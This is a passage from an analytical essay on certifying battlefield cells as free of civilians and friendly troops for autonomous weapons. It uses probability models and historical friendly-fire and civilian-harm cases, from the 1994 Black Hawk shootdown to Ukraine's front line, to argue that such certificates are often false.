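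Lawyers disagree about whether a strike based on an outdated label is a war crime. Just Security argued in March that the duty to verify targets requires reasonably current data, and that a label years out of date is hard to reconcile with that duty when the school was visible in public satellite images. But it doubted that the strike was a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which requires intent and knowledge, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. The UN mission treated recklessness as enough. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The ignored alerts, which became public only in July, help the mission's argument, because an officer who dismisses a warning that an entry is old knows that the entry may be wrong,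 even if he doesn't know that there are children in the building.

Even a low rate of change produces many errors in a long list. Suppose one site in a hundred changes its use each year. After ten years, about 96 sites on a list of 1,000 would have changed at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent). Most of those would not have become schools, but nobody could tell which ones had without checking the sites again.

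The Minab coordinates may have been only days old, but a certificate's duration has to run from the last time someone observed the fact it certifies. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software is well suited to comparing an old label with last month's satellite image. But if CNN's sources are right, software had already flagged the problem and people overrode it. A system that issues no certificate until someone makes a new observation would be harder to ignore than another alert.

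### How soon somebody walks in

For people on foot, a simple model gives the chance that an empty cell stays empty. Assume that people outside it are spread evenly and walk in straight lines in random directions. Half of those near the boundary are heading away from the cell. The other half approach at every angle, from head-on to almost parallel, and on average they close on the boundary at 2/π of their walking speed, or about 64 per cent. Multiplying one half by 2/π gives 1/π, so the average number of people who cross into the cell per hour is

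rate = *ρvP*/π

where *ρ* is the number of walkers per square kilometre, *v* is their speed and *P* is the length of the boundary. Physicists use the same reasoning to count gas molecules hitting a wall. If people arrive independently, the chance that at least one enters within a time *t* is

1 − exp(−rate × *t*)

A cell one kilometre square has a boundary of four kilometres. If there are 0.1 walkers per square kilometre, each moving at 4 kilometres an hour, they enter the cell at a rate of 0.1 × 4 × 4/π, or about 0.51 arrivals an hour.

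| Walkers per square kilometre | Arrival within 10 minutes | Within 1 hour | Within 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 40% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 5% | 26% |

A density of 0.1 means one person out walking in every ten square kilometres, which is very quiet countryside. At that density, the window could last only 71 seconds if the chance of an arrival is to stay within one per cent. At 0.01 it could last about 12 minutes. A one-hour window would require no more than one walker in about 500 square kilometres, or roughly five in all of Luxembourg.

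Better searching does little to reduce this risk. The ten-minute search in the earlier example left a 4 per cent chance that civilians were present. After an hour of arrivals at the higher density, that chance rises to about 42 per cent, and a perfect search would lower it only to 40 per cent.

The age of the evidence matters more when people stay in the cell. If everyone who enters cell 7 stays, like a family moving into an abandoned house, every arrival since 13:00 counts, and the chance that the certificate is false is 64 per cent. A fresh look at 14:00 that found nobody would cut this to 40 per cent. People passing through leave within 21 minutes, even if they walk from corner to corner, so by 14:00 the observation from 13:00 doesn't help predict whether a passer-by is in the cell. On average, 0.1 walkers will be inside when the window opens and another 0.51 will enter before it closes,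 so the chance of at least one is 46 per cent. A fresh look would reduce this to 40 per cent, while halving the window instead would reduce it to 30 per cent. Where most civilians are passing through, a commander therefore gains more from a shorter window than from newer pictures.

The arrival rate also rises in proportion to speed, so one car at 40 kilometres an hour adds as much to it as ten walkers. A larger cell has a longer boundary for people to cross, so a block of three by three kilometres has a 78 per cent chance of at least one arrival in an hour at the higher density, compared with 40 per cent for the small cell.

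### What the model leaves out

Real people follow roads, and if a lane through the cell carries one car every 20 minutes on average, the chance of at least one in an hour is 95 per cent, however empty the fields are. A river along one side lowers the chance that someone enters. People also travel in groups. If all the walkers in the example moved in families of five, the chance of an arrival within the hour would fall from 40 to about 10 per cent, but the expected number of people entering would stay the same because each arrival would bring five.

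The rate also varies with the time of day. Under a night curfew, hardly anyone may move until six in the morning, when everybody who needs water or bread sets out at once. A commander who measured the traffic at five would badly underestimate it for a window that opened at six.

The rate also depends on the fighting. An attack on cell 8 may drive its residents into cell 7, especially if cell 7 has been quiet. A strike can also draw people towards it, because neighbours come to dig out survivors and relatives come to look for their families. Just Security recounts that in Minab, a school principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room after the first missile and called their parents to collect them. A second missile then hit that room. Investigators have not yet established whether anybody reassessed the target between the missiles or whether the military had programmed them all in advance.

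A swarm of autonomous weapons could repeat this problem for an hour. If its first attack comes ten minutes into the window and raises the arrival rate tenfold, the chance that somebody enters by the end of the hour rises from 40 to 99 per cent. No observation from before the attack would have revealed the new rate, although a commander could predict from experience that rescuers would come. She could allow for this by closing the window after the first explosion, but the weapons would then need a communications link or some way to detect the explosion.

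Somebody in the cell may still come to no harm, depending on whether the weapon finds them and on its target profile. If the weapon comes across half of the people who enter and wrongly attacks one in five of those, the expected number of civilians attacked per one-hour window is 0.51 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about one in every 20 windows. If its profile covers only tanks and it mistakes one person in a thousand for a target, the figure is about one in every 4,000 windows. The certificate is false equally often in both cases. For a weapon that targets only tanks, a commander might do better to certify the expected harm, including harm from blast and fragments, than to certify an absence that will often turn out to be false. A commander using a weapon that targets people on foot needs the cell to be free of civilians.

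### When nobody can call the weapon back

If a weapon has no communications link, the commander cannot carry out her legal duty to call off an attack when a family enters the cell, even if she sees them on another drone's video. She can protect people who arrive late only through choices she makes before launch, above all the length of the window.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends combining limits on the weapon, including time limits and fail-safe mechanisms, with human supervision and control of the environment. Controlling the environment can mean using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or "excluding their presence for the duration of the operation". Guards on the roads into cell 7 would lower the arrival rate, whereas an expiry time only limits the time in which people can arrive. But guards can rarely be posted on ground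 the enemy holds.

An expiry time built into the weapon is still useful because it works under jamming. But people who arrive during a one-hour window and stay are at risk for an average of 30 minutes. If the commander instead opens six ten-minute windows and someone searches the cell before each, the average falls to five minutes, provided the search finds them and she keeps the next window closed. Small drones suit this method. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar reached their area in about ten minutes, so a unit could send several small batches, each after a new search, instead of one large batch. But the enemy could move during the pauses, and the surveillance drone would have to get its pictures back before every launch.

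Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it receives no signal. It can carry on until someone orders it to stop, but then jamming can block the order and the attack continues. Or it can stop unless someone renews its permission by radio, say every two minutes. Jamming would then end the attack, which protects civilians but also gives the enemy a defense. Carey wants autonomy because jamming cuts links, so he cannot rely on renewal by radio.

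Carey's Lieber Institute post does not specify what a drone should do in the restrictive mode it enters when its window expires. It could fly home if it has enough battery, or land and disarm itself. If it loses power over a village, it can injure someone without selecting a target. The drone also needs time to finish any attack before the window closes. A 300-metre dive at 20 metres per second takes 15 seconds, so the drone must stop choosing targets at least that long before the deadline.

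### Navigation drift

A boundary stored in a weapon's memory protects people outside it only if the weapon can locate itself accurately. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its own measured movements, but small errors add up. If the estimate is off by 200 metres, the drone could attack someone 200 metres outside the cell and log the attack as inside it.

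The commander can deal with this by also certifying a margin around the cell. For a square cell with sides of length *L* and a possible error *e* in any direction, the area that must be empty grows from *L*² to *L*² + 4*Le* + π*e*². Or the commander can move the programmed boundary inwards by *e* on every side, which leaves the weapon a square with sides of *L* − 2*e* to search. The table assumes a one-square-kilometre cell and an invented drift of ten metres per minute.

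| Minutes without a position fix | Possible error | Ground that must be empty if the boundary stays | Ground left to hunt in if the boundary moves inwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 1.00 km² | 1.00 km² |
| 10 | 100 m | 1.43 km² | 0.64 km² |
| 20 | 200 m | 1.93 km² | 0.36 km² |
| 50 | 500 m | 3.79 km² | none |

After 20 minutes, the commander has to search almost twice the area of the cell or give up nearly two-thirds of it. After 50 minutes, a weapon confined to the certified square kilometre has nowhere left to attack. A long flight makes the certificate less reliable because the area to search is larger and has a longer boundary for people to cross.

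The margin must also cover errors other than drift. The weapon's estimate of the distance to a target may be wrong, and fragments from its warhead spread after impact. If drift adds 100 metres, the error in locating the target adds 30 metres and the fragments add 50 metres, the commander needs a margin of 180 metres to cover the worst case. To apply Carey's limit on drift, engineers would also have to state how often the real error exceeds the stated one, since a margin that covers 95 per cent of flights still lets one drone in twenty stray beyond it.

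Drones can correct their drift by comparing camera pictures with a stored map. This works less well over snow, open water or ground that shelling has changed since the map was made. The battlefield map a drone navigates by can therefore go out of date, as the record of a building's use did in Minab.

### Earlier weapons that searched after launch

The US Navy faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when it introduced an anti-ship Tomahawk that could fly more than 400 kilometres, well beyond the horizon of the ship that fired it. The missile flew at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, so a flight of that length took about half an hour. By then, a warship travelling at 30 knots could be anywhere within 28 kilometres of its last known position, a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. The missile flew to the expected area and used its radar to search for a ship.

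A neutral tanker in the same area could also give a strong radar echo, and nobody could redirect the missile after launch. If the report of the warship's position was already half an hour old at launch, the warship could have moved twice as far, and the area it might be in grew fourfold, to about 9,700 square kilometres. With one neutral ship per 1,000 square kilometres, that area would contain almost ten neutral ships on average instead of two or three. The navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s without firing it in combat. The withdrawal alone does not prove that the danger to neutral ships was decisive, because the end of the Cold War had by then removed most of the need for the missile.

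Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack, stay in the air for longer still. Operators of many models choose the target by video link, but the Israeli Harpy, developed in the 1980s, searches by itself for the signals of air-defence radars and dives into the source. It can circle for two hours or more. In the model above, at the higher density, there is a 64 per cent chance that somebody walks into the cell within two hours. A farmer who walks in does not emit radar signals, so he is in danger mainly if he is close to a radar when the Harpy hits it. This narrow target profile protects him far better than a certificate with a two-hour window could, though it would not protect people living below a radar on the roof of an apartment block.

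A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it, and a traditional one has no set expiry and may remain active for decades. However few people are about, the chance that someone enters the minefield approaches certainty as *t* grows. Even with only one walker in 10,000 square kilometres, the probability that someone enters a given cell of one square kilometre within a year is about 99 per cent.

Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but an older set of rules, which a UN weapons conference amended in 1996, allows them under conditions that resemble Carey's. Because self-destruct mechanisms sometimes fail, the rules set a maximum failure rate for mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. At least 90 per cent must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Forces that lay mines by hand without these mechanisms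 must generally fence, mark and guard the area to keep civilians out.

Carey's post gives no such figure for drones. If the expiry mechanism failed in one drone in 1,000, a force that launched 50,000 drones would have 50 that could keep attacking after their windows closed. Most of those, if small, would run out of battery within the hour, but one that landed intact with a live warhead could still kill whoever picked it up after the certificate expired.

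## Knowing where friendly forces are

Certifying a cell also means stating that no friendly forces are in it, and a commander can check this much better than she can check for civilians. She can order her own troops out of cell 7, follow them on a map and ask each unit by radio where it is. If a platoon doesn't answer, she knows which one to look for. Even so, armies still attack their own soldiers. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 146 Americans who died in action in the 1991 Gulf War, according to UPI (2003).

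### How armies keep track of their own troops

The simplest method is to order every unit to leave the cell by a certain time. This works only if each unit receives the order and knows its own position. In 1991, an American cavalry unit knew that friendly forces might be across the boundary between two army corps. Its leaders crossed the boundary because they had not worked out where they were, according to *Investigation of a U.S. Army Fratricide Incident* by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The unit mistook people around some buildings for enemy troops and fired, killing an American engineer who was waiting for someone to recover a disabled vehicle.

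Position transmitters reduce this risk by sending each unit's coordinates to a shared map. The US Army was speeding up work on one such system, Blue Force Tracking, after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But a symbol on the map marks where a unit was when it last reported. If a patrol walks at 4 kilometres an hour and its last report is 15 minutes old, it may be a kilometre from its symbol. By the end of a one-hour window it could be 5 kilometres away. The commander would have to account for every patrol within that distance of the cell, or order them all to stay where they are.

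Jamming can block position reports, and a patrol close to the enemy may keep radio silence so that nobody can locate it by its transmissions. If the software keeps displaying the last position it received, a patrol that has gone silent looks the same as one that is resting.

Recognition signals are meant to identify friendly forces at the moment of attack. In an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, an aircraft or missile battery sends a coded radio signal, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or set to the wrong code. Suppose an area contains 95 friendly aircraft and five enemy ones, and 5 per cent of the friendly transponders fail to reply. On average, 4.75 friendly aircraft will be silent along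 with the five enemy ones, so nearly half of the silent aircraft will be friendly.

Soldiers use coloured panels, lights and smoke to identify themselves, but pilots can misread these signals. In 2003, two American pilots attacked a British convoy in Iraq after mistaking its orange recognition panels for rocket launchers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pentagon releases video of deadly friendly-fire attack on British convoy* reports that their ground controller had told them there were no friendly forces in the area, and mentioned a friendly column only after the attack. In Afghanistan in 2006, an American pilot mistook smoke from a Canadian position for the mark on his target. Investigators noted that the Canadians lacked proper identification markers and that their air controller had slept only four hours in three days, according to CP24's *U.S. probe of 2006 Afghan friendly fire critical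 of Canada*.

A signal is also useless if the attacker's sensor cannot detect it. In June 2014, an American B-1B bomber killed five American soldiers and an Afghan in eastern Afghanistan. The soldiers wore infrared strobe lights that the bomber's targeting camera couldn't detect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Poor Communications, JTAC's Mistake Led to Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that the controller on the ground had misjudged what the aircraft's targeting system could do. To anyone who believed the camera could detect strobes, an image without them would have looked like proof that no Americans were there.

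Allies often work on separate networks, so they post liaison officers to each other's headquarters. A liaison officer can pass on only what his own headquarters knows, and his warning may arrive after the strike window has opened. The last protection is a no-fire area around troops who have to stay, which depends on everyone reading the boundary the same way. Planners can define a kill box by a grid, terrain features or a radius around a point. Neuenswander and colleagues report that American forces in Korea decided in 2008 to keep their own system, in which an area's colour stands for an altitude layer. Elsewhere, blue or purple shows which kinds of weapon may fire into the box. The 2021 test of a common standard covered more than a dozen command systems. Fillman and DeFore warn that any digital link that people assume works but have not tested is a risk.

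### The Black Hawks of April 1994

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters and helicopters belonged to the same operation, which protected the Kurds by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the official investigation and explains how the pilots missed information that others had.

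The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft flying over Turkey, knew that the Black Hawks had taken off and were heading into the zone, but the F-15 pilots did not. The daily flight order listed times for other aircraft but only "as required" for the helicopters, because their schedule was uncertain. The fighters had to search the zone for hostile aircraft at the start of the day's mission, and nobody else was supposed to enter until they had finished. A pilot who relied on that rule had reason to think any aircraft already there was not friendly.

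The fighters' radar picked up two slow contacts, and the pilots interrogated them with IFF. The Black Hawks were using a code meant for outside the zone, as their crews routinely did, because nobody had told them it was wrong. The investigating board's president blamed the wrong code for the missing reply, but a later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should have received one anyway. The lead pilot said that day that a more secure mode had at first given a friendly reply. He later testified that the reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to a fault. Nobody has established why the IFF system failed.

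The AWACS was receiving the helicopters' signals during the same minutes, intermittently at first and then continuously for two minutes, until the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screen to tell apart. The fighter pilots told the AWACS crew twice that they had unknown contacts, and both times the crew failed to mention the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews could not hear these exchanges because they were on another radio frequency.

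Each fighter then made one pass to identify the helicopters by eye. The lead pilot looked for three or four seconds and concluded that they were Iraqi Hinds. Hinds carry weapons on stub wings, and these Black Hawks had fuel tanks in the same place. He told GAO that he assumed they were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. When he asked his wingman to confirm, the wingman replied "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters.

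An officer aboard the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, and standing orders required the pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to him. They didn't. He knew of the interception, but was still considering whether it might be an Iraqi trap when the pilots fired. Officials saw no need for haste, because the helicopters were so slow that the fighters could have gone back to refuel and still caught them inside the zone.

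The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that a series of safeguards had failed. The missing flight times undermined several of them at once. A pilot who expected Black Hawks would have been more likely to believe a one-second friendly reply, or to make a second pass. An official who took part in the later inquiries counted more than 130 separate mistakes, yet some of the remedies were simple. Within days, commanders began to put helicopter flight times in the daily order, fit the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters, and paint white stripes on the helicopters' rotor blades.

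### Nasiriyah, 23 March 2003

The wrong information at Nasiriyah was about which Marine company was in front. On 23 March 2003, Marines were fighting for two bridges in this southern Iraqi city, on the route to Baghdad. Charlie Company had taken the northern bridge and asked for air support because it was under heavy artillery, mortar and rocket fire. Two American A-10 attack planes responded.

A Marine captain, an air controller with another company southeast of the bridge, had heard that no friendly troops were ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle* says he believed that he was with the lead unit and that only Iraqis were north of the canal. He cleared the planes to attack vehicles north of the bridge. The vehicles belonged to Charlie Company, and the planes made several runs before someone told the pilots to stop.

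Charlie Company knew where it was. The battalion commander would have known too, and investigators concluded that the captain should have asked him, according to the NZ Herald. The Southeast Missourian's *Communication breakdown blamed for friendly fire incident* quotes investigators as also finding "communications problems throughout the battalion". The battle plan had also changed during the day. If the captain could not reach everyone, he may have relied on what the plan had led him to expect, which would have been reliable that morning but was wrong by the time he gave clearance.

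Investigators found that the pilots had acted appropriately on the information they had, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004). They never established how many Marines the A-10s killed. Of the 18 Marines who died that day, eight were certainly killed by enemy fire. The other ten had been fighting Iraqis while the A-10s attacked, so friendly fire may have killed all, some or none of them. Morris (2004), in *Pentagon's Endless Friendly Fire Probe*, complained that relatives were still waiting for answers a year later.

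### The Patriot shootdowns

Earlier the same day, before dawn, an American Patriot missile battery destroyed a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In early April another battery shot down an American Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Nathan White. Between the two incidents, the crew of an American F-16 fired a missile at a Patriot radar that had locked on to them, damaging the radar but hurting nobody, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

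These cases are closest to Carey's proposal, because software did much of the identification. The Patriots were meant to shoot down ballistic missiles, and could also defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. The software classified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile and the other aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries' operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when there is no time to check, but in this war there were few Iraqi missiles and many friendly aircraft.

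The batteries fired at nine Iraqi missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, so the batteries shot down only about one flight in 20,000. If a system encounters thousands of friends for every enemy, a large share of its targets can be friendly even though it almost never mistakes a friend for an enemy.

The Defense Science Board also found that the secure IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and that data links between air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. According to the British account, reported by The Register (2004), the crew was inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked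 equipment that could have helped it recognise the aircraft. Patriot officers had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, according to an American army briefing described by Government Executive.

The board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which resembles Carey's idea of keeping friendly forces and autonomous weapons apart. It also wanted operators to have more control over each battery. Operators cannot control a drone that has lost its link, so Carey's scheme relies much more on keeping friendly forces out of the cell.

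### Drones in Ukraine

Public reports from Ukraine mostly describe soldiers shooting down their own side's drones. Russian air-defence teams often do not know the flight paths of friendly drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, a Ukrainian report from April 2026 that cites The Moscow Times. Some soldiers pass the wreckage off as Ukrainian to collect a reward, which also hides the mistake. The radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov says in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs* that Ukrainian interceptor-drone crews have very little time to identify a target and sometimes destroy their own side's aircraft.

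Ukraine and Russia are both developing electronic identification for drones. Ukrainian developers presented UA DroneID in 2025, with support from two ministries, according to The Odessa Journal's *‘Aerorozvidka’ and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe* (2025). It is meant to let soldiers tell their own drones from the enemy's and coordinate flights in real time. Standardised identification also makes it simpler to operate fleets of drones from different manufacturers, according to dev.ua (2025). UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Friend or Foe Recognition Into Battlefield Drones* reports that the Russian state company Rostec has tested an identifier weighing less than 90 grams on a surveying drone.

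These systems help a soldier on the ground recognise a drone. A certificate depends on whether a drone searching cell 7 can recognise and avoid the friendly soldier below it, who carries no such identifier. He could carry a transmitter, but the enemy might use its signal to find him, and jamming might stop the drone from receiving it. The ten drones near Chasiv Yar reportedly attacked anyone they found, so any Ukrainian scout in their area would have been a target.

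Neither army publishes figures on how often its drones attack its own troops, and the lack of figures is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Both sides use similar small drones, so soldiers who find a comrade dead after an explosion will probably blame the enemy, and a drone without a video link leaves no recording to correct them. Drones controlled through an optical fibre can prevent some of these attacks, because the operator can watch until impact and break off. They now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

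Pilots still shoot down friendly aircraft, as they did in 1994. On 1 October 2026, a Russian Su-35 fighter shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter in the Voronezh region, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down*. Soldiers cannot solve this problem by assuming that unknown aircraft are friendly. In January 2024, an enemy drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, and early reports suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for a returning American drone, according to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024).

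### What a roster makes possible

Suppose 40 friendly units are operating near cell 7. If 39 report from outside it and one is silent, the commander knows which unit she still has to locate, and can keep the cell closed until it answers. The method fails only if a unit gives the wrong position or the roster is incomplete, for example because it omits an allied patrol or a special forces team. No such roster exists for civilians. A census lists residents but leaves out the family that fled to the cell last week, and the commander learns nothing from a villager's silence because nobody expected him to report.

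The roster also helps staff check certificates afterwards. By comparing patrols' position logs with the certificates, they can count false clearances even when nobody was killed, and work out how often certificates are wrong about friendly forces. They can't do this for civilians, because a shepherd who crosses the cell unharmed leaves no log to compare.

When soldiers die, their unit notices at the next roll call that they are missing. After the 1994 shootdown, the defence secretary ordered an investigation the same day. By contrast, counts of the civilians killed in Tokhar still range from seven to more than 120. Nasiriyah is an intermediate case, because the Marines knew which of their men were dead but not who had killed them.

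Finding out who is in the cell is one part of the problem, and here armies must make more mistakes about civilians than about friendly troops, who carry radios and obey orders. A commander learns that someone is in the cell only if somebody on her side knows it and the message reaches her. Suppose 95 per cent of messages get through. If somebody knows where friendly troops are 99 per cent of the time, she learns of them in 94 per cent of cases. If somebody knows about civilians half of the time, she learns of them in only 48 per cent. A perfect network would raise these figures to 99 and 50 per cent. Better communication could have prevented the attacks of 1994 and at Nasiriyah, but it cannot reveal civilians whom nobody has seen, such as a family in a cellar.

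As with the air strikes in Iraq and Syria, however, the known cases do not give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of times a controller correctly said an area was clear. Before the Black Hawks were shot down, the same operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. The Gulf War figure of 24 per cent is a share of deaths, and it was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans. If they had killed 1,000 more, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have been 3 per cent.

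Friendly troops are also more exposed than civilians in some ways. Commanders send soldiers towards the enemy, while many civilians flee. A target profile that covers only tanks usually won't match a farmer who walks into the cell, but it will match a friendly tank, especially in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet designs. An army could therefore have a worse record of avoiding its own troops than of avoiding civilians.

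The record with friendly forces is still a useful test because an army can measure it. Suppose a headquarters checks its patrols' logs and finds that one in 50 of its certificates that a cell held no friendly forces was false. It could hardly claim to be 99 per cent sure that its cells hold no civilians unless it had separate evidence that civilians rarely go there.

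## Places assumed or declared to be free of civilians

Commanders usually have some belief about whether civilians are in a place before any drone searches it. They may think it is empty because an official declared it so, because somebody ordered the residents to leave, or because it seems too dangerous to live in. This belief sets the starting chance in Bayes' rule that civilians are present, and it can affect the final estimate more than the search does. If a commander assumes a 2 per cent chance when the right figure is 50 per cent, she will still underestimate the risk about fortyfold after the ten-minute search described earlier.

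### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

In a free-fire zone in the Vietnam War, American and South Vietnamese forces could bomb and shell without asking local officials about each target. A South Vietnamese official, normally the province chief, had to approve the zone itself. The American command renamed these areas "specified strike zones" in 1965, but soldiers kept using the old name. The rules of engagement described them as areas with no known friendly forces or population, which sounds much like Carey's low-risk cell.

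The province chief often had little way of knowing who lived in a zone. Many areas became free-fire zones because his government had lost control of them, so his officials and police could no longer go there to count people. He could truthfully say that he knew of no friendly population there, even if civilians remained. The word "friendly" could also exclude civilians, such as a farmer who paid taxes to the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas.

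Sometimes troops emptied the area themselves. During Operation Cedar Falls in January 1967, they removed about 6,000 people, most of them children, from villages in and around the "Iron Triangle" north of Saigon, and flattened the houses. Commanders will rarely have better grounds for thinking that a place is empty. Bernard Rogers, an American general who took part, flew over the area two days after the operation ended. In an official army study published in 1974, he recalled seeing many people on bicycles and on foot who "appeared to be Viet Cong".

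They may well have been guerrillas, who had used the area for years. But villagers returning for their buried rice would have looked much the same from a helicopter. Either way, people were back within two days, and the evacuation had made them more likely to be taken for enemies.

### What an evacuation order changes

Armies more often tell civilians to leave than remove them. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Civilians who stay after a warning keep their protection. Under Article 51, they lose it only while they take a direct part in hostilities, which does not include staying at home. After a warning, the attacker must still verify targets and weigh the expected harm to anyone who stayed.

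An order is also weak evidence that any particular cell is empty, even if nearly everyone obeys it. Take an invented town of 10,000 people spread over ten square kilometres, and divide it into cells of one square kilometre. Suppose those who stay live in groups of five, scattered at random, with an average of *g* groups per cell. The chance that a cell holds at least one group is

1 − exp(−*g*)

The ten-minute search misses each group with probability exp(−1.8), or about 17 per cent. If it finds nobody, the average number of groups still in the cell is *g* × exp(−1.8), which replaces *g* in the formula.

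| Residents who stay | Groups per cell | Chance that a cell is occupied | Chance after a search finds nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 1% | 2 | 86% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 3% |

Even if an evacuation moved 99 per cent of the residents, which would be a remarkable success, most cells would still be occupied. If the people who stay gather in groups of 25, more cells are empty, and a town where 5 per cent stay then has the same figures as the second row. But if they gather in cellars, as people under bombardment often do, the chance stays at 86 per cent however long the drone searches.

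### Gaza's restricted areas

On 13 October 2023, the Israeli army told everyone in the northern Gaza Strip, about 1.1 million people, to move south within 24 hours. A week later, aircraft dropped leaflets warning that anyone who stayed might be considered an accomplice of a terrorist organisation. The army told reporters it did not intend to treat people who stayed as members of a terrorist organisation. A year after the order, the UN relief agency UNRWA estimated that at least 400,000 people were still in the north, more than a third of the number ordered to leave. Some were too old or ill to travel, and others feared the journey or had heard that aircraft were bombing the south too.

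Inside Gaza, soldiers also described smaller areas where they treated anyone who entered as hostile. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported on these "kill zones" in March 2024, and in 2025 the veterans' group Breaking the Silence published similar accounts from the buffer zone along the border. Most of the soldiers spoke anonymously, and the army says its orders forbid deliberate attacks on civilians. But the accounts come from different units and periods and largely agree, including that Palestinians often could not tell where a zone began. People can easily cross a boundary marked only on the army's map without knowing it, so crossing one gave soldiers little reason to infer hostile intent.

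Soldiers who believe that everyone in an area is hostile can also discount visible signs that someone is not. On 15 December 2023, Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three Israeli hostages who had escaped their captors. The men had taken off their shirts, and one carried a white cloth on a stick. The army's first inquiry found that the soldiers had broken the rules of engagement.

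Bayes' rule shows how such a belief can outweigh strong evidence. Suppose a soldier thinks that 99.9 per cent of the people in a district are hostile, and that a harmless person is 100 times as likely as a hostile one to appear shirtless with a white flag. When the soldier sees a man like this, the odds that he is hostile fall from 999 to one to about ten to one, which is still a 91 per cent chance. If the soldier had started at 90 per cent, the same evidence would have lowered the chance to about 8 per cent. A certificate that a cell holds no civilians encourages a starting belief like the 99.9 per cent one. If engineers program a weapon to treat the certificate as certain, no evidence its sensors collect can change the conclusion.

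### The Ukrainian front-line belt

No official declared the belt along the Ukrainian front free of civilians, but a commander might assume it is, reasoning that moving there is so dangerous that only soldiers would do it. Carey's Lieber Institute post cites a depth of 25 kilometres on each side, as well as assessments of 15 to 20 kilometres. Along a front of roughly 1,200 kilometres, a depth of 25 kilometres gives an area of 30,000 square kilometres on each side, about the size of Belgium.

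Local officials' counts show that a few per cent of residents stay even when their town becomes a battlefield. In early March 2023, about 4,000 civilians remained in Bakhmut, out of some 70,000 before the invasion. Pokrovsk still had about 1,200 of its 60,000 in the autumn of 2025. In Chasiv Yar, the head of the town's administration counted 682 people in the spring of 2024, out of about 12,500 before the invasion. A few weeks or months later, a Ukrainian unit reportedly sent its ten "Terminator" drones to that part of the front. It is not known whether any of the 682 were near the drones' search area, but nobody could have assumed the district was empty.

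The people who stay are disproportionately old. According to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), people aged 60 or over made up more than 45 per cent of the civilians killed in front-line areas that year, though they are a quarter of the national population. The head of the mission said short-range drones had made many of these areas "effectively uninhabitable". Yet the same drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, up from 226 and 1,528 in 2024. Other people enter these areas to help. On 25 December 2025, a drone hit a car of volunteers evacuating residents of Kostiantynivka, killing one.

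Short-range drones killed an average of 75 civilians a month over the six months of 2026 cited here, up from 48 a month in 2025. In February they killed 52 civilians and injured 222, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — February 2026* (2026). They killed 66 in March, by the UN monitors' count in RBC-Ukraine's *UN names deadliest weapon for civilians in Ukraine* (2026), and 64 in May, according to UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026). The toll rose to 89 in June and 111 in July, when another 710 people were injured. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* describes July's casualties as the highest monthly figure of the war for these weapons. In October the drones killed 68 and injured 380, according to the monitors' *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026).

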